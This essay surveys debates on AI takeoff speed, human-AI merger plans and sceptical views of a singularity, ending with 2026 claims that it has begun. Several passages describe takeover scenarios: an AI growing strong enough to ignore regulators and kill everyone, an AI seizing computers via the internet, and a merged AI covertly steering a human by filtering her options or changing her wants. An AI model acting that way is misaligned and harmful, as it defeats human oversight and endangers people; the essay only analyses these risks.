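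Lifland gives a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder, which leaves 40% for a longer takeoff. A takeoff of five years from the Automated Coder is therefore possible, but longer than he expects.

### Christiano's economic definition

In a 2018 essay, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has experienced.

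The definition does not set the takeoff's total length, but it implies several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme stage. Davidson's simulations come close to Christiano's dividing line. Five years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time for world output was 8.4 years. It fell to 2.4 years with two years left and 0.7 years with one year left. Davidson warned that real growth would be slower, because his model lets businesses use new AI as soon as it exists.

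Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still enormously useful. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker one that could still transform it, and made a fortune. Investors therefore have a strong incentive to fund the weaker system first.

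Yudkowsky discussed the essay point by point in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that weaker versions usually come first but denied that their effects are nearly as large. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

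Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that natural selection did not favor chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology, so a small change could bring a large gain in those abilities. In his view, AI companies are always looking for useful abilities and would pick up such gains early. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for the ability to build nuclear plants either. A brain shaped by making hand axes and outwitting rivals was general enough to do it, so a modest change in design can produce very broad abilities. This shows that a jump is possible, but not that AI developers will make one before their weaker systems have had large effects.

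Christiano also argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that "before" could mean five days as easily as five years. He returned to his comparison with a nuclear reactor, where raising the average number of new neutrons per neutron from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a dying reaction into a growing one.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sides mostly with Christiano. Interns do much of the work in some laboratories even though they could not run one, and early coding assistants had probably already made AI research slightly easier without starting an intelligence explosion. A sudden takeoff would require a long stretch in which better AI brought almost no extra help, followed by a huge jump. That is possible, but it needs its own evidence. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

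Yudkowsky's strongest objection is to measuring takeoff by economic output. Like Davidson, he thought bottlenecks could keep better AI from raising output, and he blamed regulation above all. He therefore expected ordinary growth to continue until an AI became powerful enough to ignore regulators, at which point it would kill everyone. The four-year doubling would then never happen, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test even if the AI's abilities had risen steadily for five years. This objection counts against the measure, but it does not show that AI's abilities will rise suddenly.

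Davidson's view falls between the two. He agreed with Christiano that progress will probably be continuous, but argued that continuous progress can still be very fast. He put the chance of a substantial jump near the human level at about 6%, defining such a jump as more than ten years of progress at the previous rate arriving all at once.

### The assumptions that matter most

Of the inputs Davidson tested, the computation needed to train strong AI changed the length of takeoff most, followed by the size of the gap in effective compute. If the training requirement is low, the largest training run will still use only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can close much of the gap by buying or renting more chips.

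The penalty for working in parallel came next. Doubling the number of researchers does not double the rate of discovery, because some of them duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. A million AI researchers might therefore speed up progress much less than their number suggests. The length of the takeoff also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and on how much the tasks that only people can do slow down the rest.

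Another important input is how far an AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which producing 100 solutions to a math problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. If this works for most tasks, developers could automate all cognitive work with a training run perhaps 10 to 1,000 times smaller than they would otherwise need. Davidson expected them to have plenty of computing power for the longer thinking, since the chips that can train a strong AI can also run an enormous number of copies.

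His model leaves out training data and assumes that strong AI needs no fundamentally new approach. A shortage of suitable data could add years to the timeline, and an unexpected discovery could take years off it.

Davidson's estimates also assume that nobody makes an unusual effort to slow AI down. They allow for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for holding back a system for more than six months because of its dangers. Two six-month delays would lengthen a three-year takeoff by a third.

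## The case for a gradual merger of humans and AI

A takeoff that lasts years would give people time to change as well. Some writers conclude that everyone could keep up with AI, because people will connect their brains to it and become more intelligent as it does. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes this case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

### Kurzweil's path to 2045

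Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design, so the technology becomes exponentially cheaper. In 2005 he estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. A constant ten-year doubling time gives about 15,000 years. He thinks most people miss this acceleration because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

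In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, which means a doubling about every sixteen months. The earlier book put the doubling time for computer capacity at roughly a year, which would have multiplied capacity by about 260,000 over eighteen years. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since only the later one is per dollar, but the difference makes his remark that the singularity is on schedule seem optimistic, even if such growth can continue.

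Kurzweil's next step is human-level AI by 2029. He equates this with passing a strict version of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse by text so well that people can't tell it from a human. He points out that such a machine would have to hide some of its abilities, because instant answers to every math problem would give it away. His human-level AI would therefore already be far better than the best people in most fields.

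He expects that in the 2030s nanotechnology will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. These computers would work like extra layers of neurons. By then, he writes, the nonbiological part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. He expects people to have extended their minds many millions-fold by 2045.

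Kurzweil considers this merger to be the singularity. In 2005 he wrote that only people who had not enhanced themselves would see the change as tearing human history apart. He made the same point more directly in his 2024 book, writing that people will improve their own thinking quickly enough to adapt.

| Step | 2005 book | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating returns | Computer capacity doubles about every year | Computing power per dollar doubles about every 16 months |
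| Human-level AI | 2029, by Kurzweil's later account | 2029 |
| Joining brains to computers | Several decades away | Cloud connection in the 2030s |
| Singularity | The culmination of the merger, around 2045 by his later account | The merger itself, around 2045 |

The opening chapter of the 2005 book gives only "before the middle of this century" as the time of the steepest change, but Fortune (2026) also traces both dates to that book.

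Kurzweil's schedule doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own development. Going from a thousand times the brain's capacity to a million times takes ten doublings, or about thirteen years at sixteen months each. A connection that opened in 2032 with a thousandfold advantage would reach a millionfold in 2045 on the hardware trend alone. But Kurzweil also expects self-improving AI in the 2030s. If that AI improved much faster than the hardware, systems not connected to humans might be far ahead of people with the connection long before 2045.

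### Vinge's easier road

In his 1993 essay, Vinge called the human-centered route to superhuman intellect "intelligence amplification". He thought it would probably be much easier than AI alone, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. Adding to a working mind should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then building one.

Most of his examples needed no surgery. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing decision software that both advised its user and took guidance from them. He also discussed direct links between brains and computers, including experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might learn to use a computer connection present during development.

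Vinge hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, but he ended up unsure. An early reader warned him that amplification would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has made people treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human. In notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he wrote that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, though it could come gradually.

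Hanson's doubts about a runaway AI also apply to amplified people. If progress comes from many small inventions, a better link to the brain would be one more useful tool, and its users would become more productive without leaving everyone else far behind. Vinge's 2010 notes contain a possible reply. He counted hundreds of thousands of researchers working on AI, interfaces, networks and sensors, and he thought a singularity was more likely because so many kinds of projects might lead to it.

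Many small gains can add up to an enormous change. Hanson could accept this and still deny that any one group would pull far ahead. His view is fairly favorable to a gradual merger, since it gives ordinary people time to adopt each improvement.

### Musk's faster link and Altman's merge

Elon Musk said in Dubai in 2017 that people would need to merge with machines to stay relevant, and that the main obstacle was the speed of the connection, "particularly output" (Fortune, 2017). He estimated that a person types at about ten bits per second, while computers communicate at a trillion. Teslarati quotes his hope that a faster interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem".

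Elon Musk also has a political motive for merging humans with AI. In Inverse, he argues that no company or small group should control advanced AI, and that people could prevent this by merging with it. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he compares what could happen to humanity with what happened to gorillas and chimpanzees, which humans have pushed into small corners of the world. His neural-interface company, Neuralink, aims in the long term for a symbiosis that would spread intelligence widely.

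A faster link would speed up the transfer of thoughts, but would not by itself make the brain think faster. Suppose someone takes ten seconds to judge an AI's proposal and one second to type the answer. A perfect link would cut the total from eleven seconds to ten. If the AI can make a thousand proposals in those ten seconds, it must either wait or go ahead without approval. Musk's plan therefore needs something like Kurzweil's extra layers, in which the machine also does part of the judging.

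Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted a merger for a different reason. In *The Merge* (2017), he argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. The merger could involve electrodes in the brain, or just very close friendships with chatbots.

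Altman thought the merger between humans and AI had already begun. His evidence was that phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He still described the merger as gradual in 2025, writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar.

Altman's examples show that people readily let software into their lives, but in each one the software influences the person. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms. In a reply to the essay, Hudson (2017) doubted that the merger had started and objected that Altman assumed the machines would want to bring people with them.

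### Using AI, being useful and being in charge

The case for merging combines three claims: people will use close links to AI, these links will keep human thought useful, and the links will keep humans in charge.

There is good reason to think people will use implants that connect them to AI. Many already have pacemakers, cochlear implants or electrodes that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Vinge also thought that competition would defeat any ban on advances in automation, because whoever ignored the ban would gain an advantage. But people can benefit from a technology without contributing much to what it does, just as airline passengers reach their destination without helping to fly the plane.

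It is less certain that human thought would stay useful. Vinge's idea of human-computer chess teams made sense when each partner could correct the other, but chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. A merged mind might face the same problem in other work. If its AI part can do a task better alone, consulting the brain takes time and adds mistakes. Merged minds that consulted their brains less often would then tend to outcompete the others.

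In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres gives a present-day example of how someone can rely heavily on AI while contributing almost no thought. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of anyone in it who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. Many of them may have been thinking of the same few classmates, so this doesn't show how common the practice was.

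Defenders expect a closer connection to change this. In 2023, the blogger Beren argued that brains and artificial neural networks represent information in similar ways, so fairly simple translations between them might work. People could then exchange thoughts with AI directly, without putting them into words, and could add a new skill by connecting a model that already has it. If Beren is right, a merged person could do far more. But the added model would still perform most of the new tasks, so this doesn't show that the brain's own contribution would matter.

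The writer David Brin suggested a more lasting role for the brain. In Vinge's paraphrase, computers would supply processing power as a "neo-neocortex", while the organic brain would supply desires and goals. A person could then remain in charge even if the AI did nearly all the work.

### Why the plan needs a soft takeoff

Merging with AI takes time because engineers must develop the interfaces, surgeons may have to implant them, and people must learn to use them. Suppose that AI reaches human level in January 2029 and that good neural interfaces become available in January 2035. If takeoff lasted eight months, superhuman AI would arrive more than five years before the interfaces. Even a five-year takeoff would end a year before they were available. Kurzweil's sixteen-year timeline, from 2029 to 2045, would leave people ten years to connect.

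Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, raised this problem in a talk about a film on Kurzweil's ideas. According to Wood's *Future Technology*, he compared a new kind of AI to a high-speed train and asked whether anyone could hitch a lift on it. He gave three arguments for taking a hard takeoff seriously.

Tallinn first argued that a hard takeoff doesn't depend on Kurzweil's exponential curves and requires only that computers become better than people at writing software. This is a fair answer to anyone who feels safe because the curves must eventually flatten, but training time would still make a jump within days less likely.

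He also argued that the right algorithm for AI could arrive without warning, just as Andrew Wiles surprised other mathematicians in 1993 by announcing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem more than three centuries old. The comparison is a good reason not to count on advance notice, but we can't infer from it how likely such a discovery is, or whether one discovery would be enough.

Tallinn's remaining argument was that the first AI would benefit from a hardware overhang and could then take over more computers through the internet. Leading companies now have little hardware to spare, although they could still run many copies of a finished model.

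These arguments don't make a hard takeoff probable, and Wood calls the risk very difficult to estimate. But he says even a 5% chance within twenty years would deserve serious thought, since nobody would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. A hard takeoff would make the merger plan fail when people needed it most.

A defender could reply that advanced AI would help design the interfaces, so people might not have to wait until 2035. But people would then have to trust an AI more capable than themselves to design a device that writes to their brains. They would need to know that it was on their side before the merger could make them better able to check. Hudson's objection is hardest to answer in this case, because the plan would depend on the AI's willingness to include people.

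### Who steers a merged mind?

Suppose a woman connects her brain to an AI with a thousand times its capacity, the low end of Kurzweil's estimate for the 2030s. Her brain supplies about 0.1% of their combined capacity. She wants to start a business, so the AI examines a million plans, rejects all but three, and presents those to her along with a feeling that the second is best. She picks the second and believes it was her own idea.

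The woman may still be steering, despite the figure of 0.1%. A driver controls a car much stronger than she is, because it turns when she turns the wheel and stops when she brakes. We can test whether the woman is steering by asking if the result would have been different had she wanted something else. If the AI would have planned a school had she wanted to open one, her wishes make a real difference.

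But the AI chose which three plans she saw. If it preferred a particular outcome, it could show her only plans that led there, and she couldn't review the other 999,997 without its help. The gap between her and the AI might also become too wide for explanations to work. In an exchange about Vinge's ideas, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed an analogy in which a posthuman is to a human as a human is to an insect. If the AI part were that far ahead, she might not understand even an honest summary of its reasons.

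Unlike a steering wheel, a neural interface can also change what the driver wants. If the AI part could make her want the second plan, getting what she wanted would no longer show that she was in control. It would also be hard for her to disconnect, because she might lose most of her skills and memory, and competitors who stayed connected would soon take her customers.

Brin's division of labor offers some reassurance, because the human brain already works a little like this. Older parts of it produce hunger and fear, and the neocortex plans how to respond without taking control of the whole person. Yet the neocortex sometimes overrides those drives, as when someone diets or uses contraception. It also dies with the rest of the body, whereas a computer in the cloud could keep running without its human.

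Kurzweil would probably reject the question of whether the woman or her AI chose the business. He expects no distinction between human and machine after the singularity, so the AI would be as much a part of her as her brain is. Humans would then remain in charge almost by definition, but this wouldn't help her decide whether to connect. She would want to know whether the resulting mind would still care about her children. Vinge raised this problem in 1993, when he asked what fellow-feeling a greatly expanded mind could have for the person it used to be.

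The company that runs the computers might have more control than either part of her. It could raise its prices, alter the software or cut off the service. Torres asks who would own the machines on which uploaded minds ran, and the same question applies to a brain that depends on the cloud. Spreading intelligence widely, as Musk hopes to do, would require giving many people control over those machines, as well as access to implants.

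Torres predicts that technology billionaires would merge with AI and leave everyone else behind. The evidence for this is mostly about how they live now, in gated communities and with private bunkers. Altman's essay calls for a single team whose members all care about one another, but it offers no plan for including everyone beyond a call for worldwide coordination.

Even if every merged person made good decisions, humanity as a whole might not. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world unless they merge with machines. Beren agrees that people must merge to compete but doesn't think merging is enough. Independent AI agents could copy themselves almost instantly, and they wouldn't be slowed down by a human brain. Augmented people would also compete with each other and with unaugmented people.

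Beren therefore concludes that humanity can keep control only with "a monopoly on agency", meaning that people, probably augmented, take nearly all independent action and closely supervise any remaining AI agents. Neural interfaces might help people enforce this rule, but people would still have to agree on it and stop others from breaking it.

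## The case against any singularity

Every view described so far, including the gradual merger, assumes that AI will far surpass human ability and transform the world as it does. Sceptics reject this for different reasons. Some think technical progress will level off. Others expect AI to keep improving but think society will need decades to absorb it. Others think present methods cannot produce strong AI. A person can hold any one of these views without the others, so a new AI system that is evidence against one view may not be evidence against another.

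### Will progress level off?

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that Kurzweil's singularity would not arrive by 2045. Their central idea, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, was that scientists usually need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories as they look deeper into a natural system. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake and thought it applied strongly to the brain, because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

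According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, but Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. He expected brain science to slow as researchers uncovered more complexity. He also thought that a brain scan would be of little use to people who didn't know how the scanned parts behaved, and that AI research showed no sign of exponential improvement.

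Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can simulate systems they do not understand. Today's large trained models are a better reply, because developers built them from scratch without first explaining the brain and still can't fully explain the models. Slow progress in understanding may make better designs harder to find, but it did not stop AI from becoming broadly capable. AI Impacts also points out that we can't infer from "progress is slow and there is far to go" whether AI will reach a particular level by a particular date.

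The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has a more mathematical objection to Kurzweil. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens out. The standard formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth is halfway there, and α sets the steepness. Long before t₀, this is almost the same as ordinary exponential growth. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with an S-curve that starts out the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000.

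| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After four years the two curves differ by less than 2%, too little to detect in any real data. After fifteen years one is more than thirty times the other. Kurzweil's charts of past growth therefore can't show that the growth will continue.

The early figures can't show that growth is about to stop, either. If the ceiling in the table were a million instead of 1,000, the S-curve would still be at 128 in year 7. Modis tries to locate the ceiling by also assuming that a process less than about 10% complete cannot seriously affect society. Since computing already does, its ceiling should be at most about 14 times the level at which that effect began. But computers helped to put people on the Moon in 1969, when they had a tiny fraction of the power they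 have now.

Kurzweil answers that when one technology reaches its limit, another starts a new S-curve. Modis replies that the smaller curves fit inside a larger one that also flattens. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries. His rule for locating a technology on the larger curve is that when products start to replace each other three times as often as they used to, the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted. By that rule, increasingly frequent AI releases, which Kurzweil would take as evidence of acceleration, would mean that the field was nearly exhausted.

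Modis deserves credit for making forecasts that people can check, but they have done badly:

- He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to climb from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, followed by a long lull. The International Telecommunication Union put the figure for the whole world at 68% in 2024.
- He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise at most eightfold before levelling off. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had about 3 billion, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion.
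- He expected US economic growth to slow progressively from 2013. The economy grew by 2.1% that year and by 2.8% in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

The growth figures don't help Kurzweil much, since an economy that grows by 2% or 3% a year is not accelerating. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis adds that an exponential trend implied milestones of "cosmic" importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, perhaps in AI and robotics. However, deciding what counts as a cosmic milestone takes considerable judgement.

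Even specialists find it hard to predict where an S-curve will level off. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves and notes that energy forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels. Modis is surely right that no physical quantity grows forever, but a ceiling prevents a singularity only if it is low. An S-curve that flattens far above human ability would pass through a singularity before levelling off.

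### Harder problems for smarter machines

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam argues that self-improvement would run out for a different reason, using chemistry as his example. Computers now do trillions of times more calculation per dollar than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times the work when the problem doubles in size.

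Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of that intelligence. Doubling the designer's ability would then improve the design by a factor of only √2, so an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage a further gain of 19%, and the one after it 9%. Multiplied together, the gains come to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...), which never exceeds 2, so the whole series of redesigns could at most double the first AI's intelligence.

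An earlier wording of the post, which the essayist Gwern quotes, had the AI designing a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. That would be odd, because the less intelligent human team had just built something better than itself. The later version makes more sense, but its ceiling comes from giving each AI one project of fixed length. Suppose instead that reaching intelligence N takes N² units of work in total, and that an AI of intelligence N does N units a year. Going from 10 to 11 takes 21 units, or about two years. Going from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, again about two years. Progress continues at a steady rate, and it would speed up if smarter AIs also ran in more copies. The square law alone therefore doesn't determine whether progress levels off, which depends on the measured returns to AI research.

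Naam also points to Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then ran the software for designing the next ones. Each doubling still took roughly the same time, which is good evidence that feedback need not cause acceleration. But doubling every two years multiplies the result a millionfold in forty years, and Kurzweil's timetable requires little more than that. Intel also couldn't enlarge its engineers' brains, the step Yudkowsky thinks would make the difference.

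Naam also predicted that little work on strong AI would happen, because companies had no reason to build a self-driving car with opinions of its own. But several of the largest AI companies now say they are trying to build AGI. Naam was mostly writing about sentient machines, and he may still be right that few customers want those. He mistakenly expected very general ability to require sentience, even though he noted that people had once wrongly thought the same about chess.

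William Hertling, another novelist, agreed with Naam about a hard takeoff but not about the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014), he imagines a first AI that fills 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself. If each idea needs ten hours of training and two of testing, trying them one at a time takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. Testing them in parallel would take many more machines than anyone has.

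Hardware, however, keeps getting cheaper. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first will need 100 after ten years and only one after twenty. Its owners could then run 10,000 copies on the same number of computers, or a single copy up to 10,000 times faster. Hertling compares this to chess. Perhaps a few thousand people play extremely well, but many millions of computers can run a program that beats them all. Within twenty years there would be a civilization of AIs, even if none of them had designed a smarter successor. He thinks its future would be unknowable and probably out of our control.

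Hertling's reply is strong because it concedes almost everything to Naam. It depends on cheaper hardware, but less than it did in 2014, since a company with enough chips to train a model can run a great many copies of it at once. The copies can also test ideas on small models before committing to a large one. But the reply doesn't explain how the first strong AI would arise, and copying a system that falls short of human ability would not give it the abilities it lacks.

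### Capable AI in a slow world

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a powerful tool whose effects depend on people and institutions, rather than as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also consider "normal". They do not predict that AI will stop improving, but Narayanan says the transformation will take "decades, not months or years" in an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

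The argument is that a technology moves from the laboratory to widespread use in stages, each with its own speed limit. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates this with language models. Researchers develop the model, then a company turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users learn to make simple apps with it, and only later do people adapt more deeply, for instance by having software made for each person's needs. Organizations may have to change their structure or the law, and some never manage it. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious to everyone.

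Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that self-improving AI would not change their conclusion, because the main limits lie outside the AI. Even with a better design, people would still have to persuade regulators and retrain hospital staff. They also warn against treating a disappointing new model as evidence for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. This is consistent, but it means that only the speed of AI's effects can test their theory.

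Economists make a related argument about weak links, which is that the slowest step in a job limits how fast the whole job can be done. If a project takes 100 days and AI can speed up all but ten days of the work, the project will still take at least ten days.

| Speed-up of the 90 days | Total time in days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 9.2 times |
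| 1,000 times | 10.1 | 9.9 times |
| Unlimited | 10 | 10 times |

If AI can speed up only 90 days of work in a 100-day project, the other 10 days remain, so the whole project can go at most ten times faster. Even raising the speed-up on those 90 days from a hundredfold to a thousandfold would save less than a day.

Tenfold is not a law of nature, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the idea to AI research itself. With unlimited AI labor, the most research that L human researchers can support is

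L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If 10% of tasks are left to people and σ is close to zero, research can rise tenfold, because all the researchers move to that tenth of the work. With Tadepalli's value for σ, 0.61, it can rise about 370-fold. Researchers who can run vast numbers of cheap simulations, for instance, may need fewer slow experiments.

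The limit also rises as AI learns more tasks. If AI can do all but 1% of them, the tenfold limit becomes a hundredfold one. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI never takes over the last task, and an intelligence explosion still occurs in 49% of them, though he leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments. Weak links also limit how far output can rise, not how quickly. A tenfold rise over twenty years would be growth of 12% a year, about four times the world economy's present rate.

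### How quickly people take up AI

Narayanan and Kapoor report that "thinking" chatbot models, which work through a problem before answering, had hardly any users nearly a year after their release. Their use rose sharply once OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose a suitable model automatically. This supports the distinction between models and products, though it also shows that a single redesign can remove a barrier quickly. Other barriers take more work to remove. OpenAI has engineers who develop uses such as personalized pesticide advice with customers like the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers. Such help can't reach every farm, even though a company can release a model worldwide in a day.

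Software is a good test, because AI has become so useful for writing code. In a June 2026 essay listed in their *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. The weak-link arithmetic gives one reason to agree. If writing code were a third of the work of releasing software, doing it instantly would make the whole process only one and a half times as fast. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks. AI also can't give users more hours to try new apps.

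Someone who expects a takeoff can reply that AI is starting to do the reviewing and fixing too. A more serious problem for the "normal technology" view is that AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Their systems could improve enormously while the rest of the economy barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that building powerful AI has external bottlenecks as well, and that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals. If that second claim is wrong, slow adoption offers little protection, because an AI that escaped control would not depend on businesses or consumers adopting it.

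*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the AI Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind would be close to AGI, and therefore not normal. The dispute is partly about the word "normal", which Narayanan and Kapoor also apply to electricity. They also made more specific predictions, which are easier to test: AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason for evolution to have perfected either skill in humans. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of their tools, including AI, and not because of their biology.

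They also deny that forecasting is like chess, where huge amounts of calculation give a computer a decisive advantage. In their view, trained teams with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the useful information from the available data. Better AI may improve the human teams as well as their rivals, so the outcome of a contest would depend on how much AI those teams could use.

### Are present methods enough?

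Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, thinks machines will eventually match people, but not through large language models. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes his alternative, a system that learns a model of the world, much of it from video, and uses it to predict the results of its actions. Children similarly learn that a pushed glass will fall long before they can read about it.

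LeCun has also argued that language models must fail at long tasks because they produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, an answer of 100 pieces stays on course 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 pieces almost never does. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back, which current systems often can do. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months, whereas it should have stalled if errors built up as LeCun described.

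In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks need huge amounts of data and do poorly on problems unlike those they were trained on. He wants to combine these networks with systems that follow explicit rules, as ordinary computer programs do.

METR's results also count against the strongest version of Marcus's argument, because longer tasks usually involve more situations that a model's training did not cover exactly. Marcus could answer that the tasks come from software and research, where training material is plentiful. He could also say that a network that runs code and searches for information is already partway to the hybrid he recommended. Because "present methods" now include code, search and proof-checking tools as well as the network itself, it is harder to say what would prove him wrong.

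His doubts are more convincing for work with no clear score. In an August 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Their evidence is early and comes from only two case studies, and the next models may do better. LeCun's objection would also be a much weaker argument against a singularity if his own approach worked, because it would then concern only which kind of AI leads to one.

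## Whether takeoff has already begun

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity, which sceptics rule out, had already started. Their detailed claims were more modest than the headlines, and they did not all mean the same thing by "singularity".

### What Hassabis, Altman and Clark meant

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the mildest claim. He closed Google's developer conference in May by saying "we're at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* a few hours later, he explained that he uses the term for the present era. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, had begun to work that year, and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. He seems to have used "foothills" to mean the start of a long approach.

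Elon Musk wrote on 22 July that "We are in the Singularity", without saying what he meant. Three days later, the podcast Relentless released an interview in which Sam Altman said much the same. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interpreted this to mean that AI can now improve itself, but Altman's remark was less specific. According to Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, it came about 17 minutes into a conversation on how to start a company, as Altman recalled that he and his colleagues had discussed the idea only half seriously over lunch ten years earlier.

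Altman's 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, is more careful. According to Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026), it argues that humanity has passed the "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns, but that the change will be gradual. The essay describes only a "larval version" of AI improving itself. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* points out that Altman distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code without people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been reached, because Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

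Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest argument. He told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October that the singularity had begun, by which he meant a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. He later repeated this definition in his newsletter, using a new proof in quantum computing as his example (*Import AI 480*). An AI system had found the proof on the third day of its run, and a program that checks every logical step had accepted it, but people still had to work out what it meant.

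In the speech, Clark described a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties, but it flagged some of the official answers as wrong. The physicists who had supplied those answers found errors in their own calculations, and the score rose to 98%.

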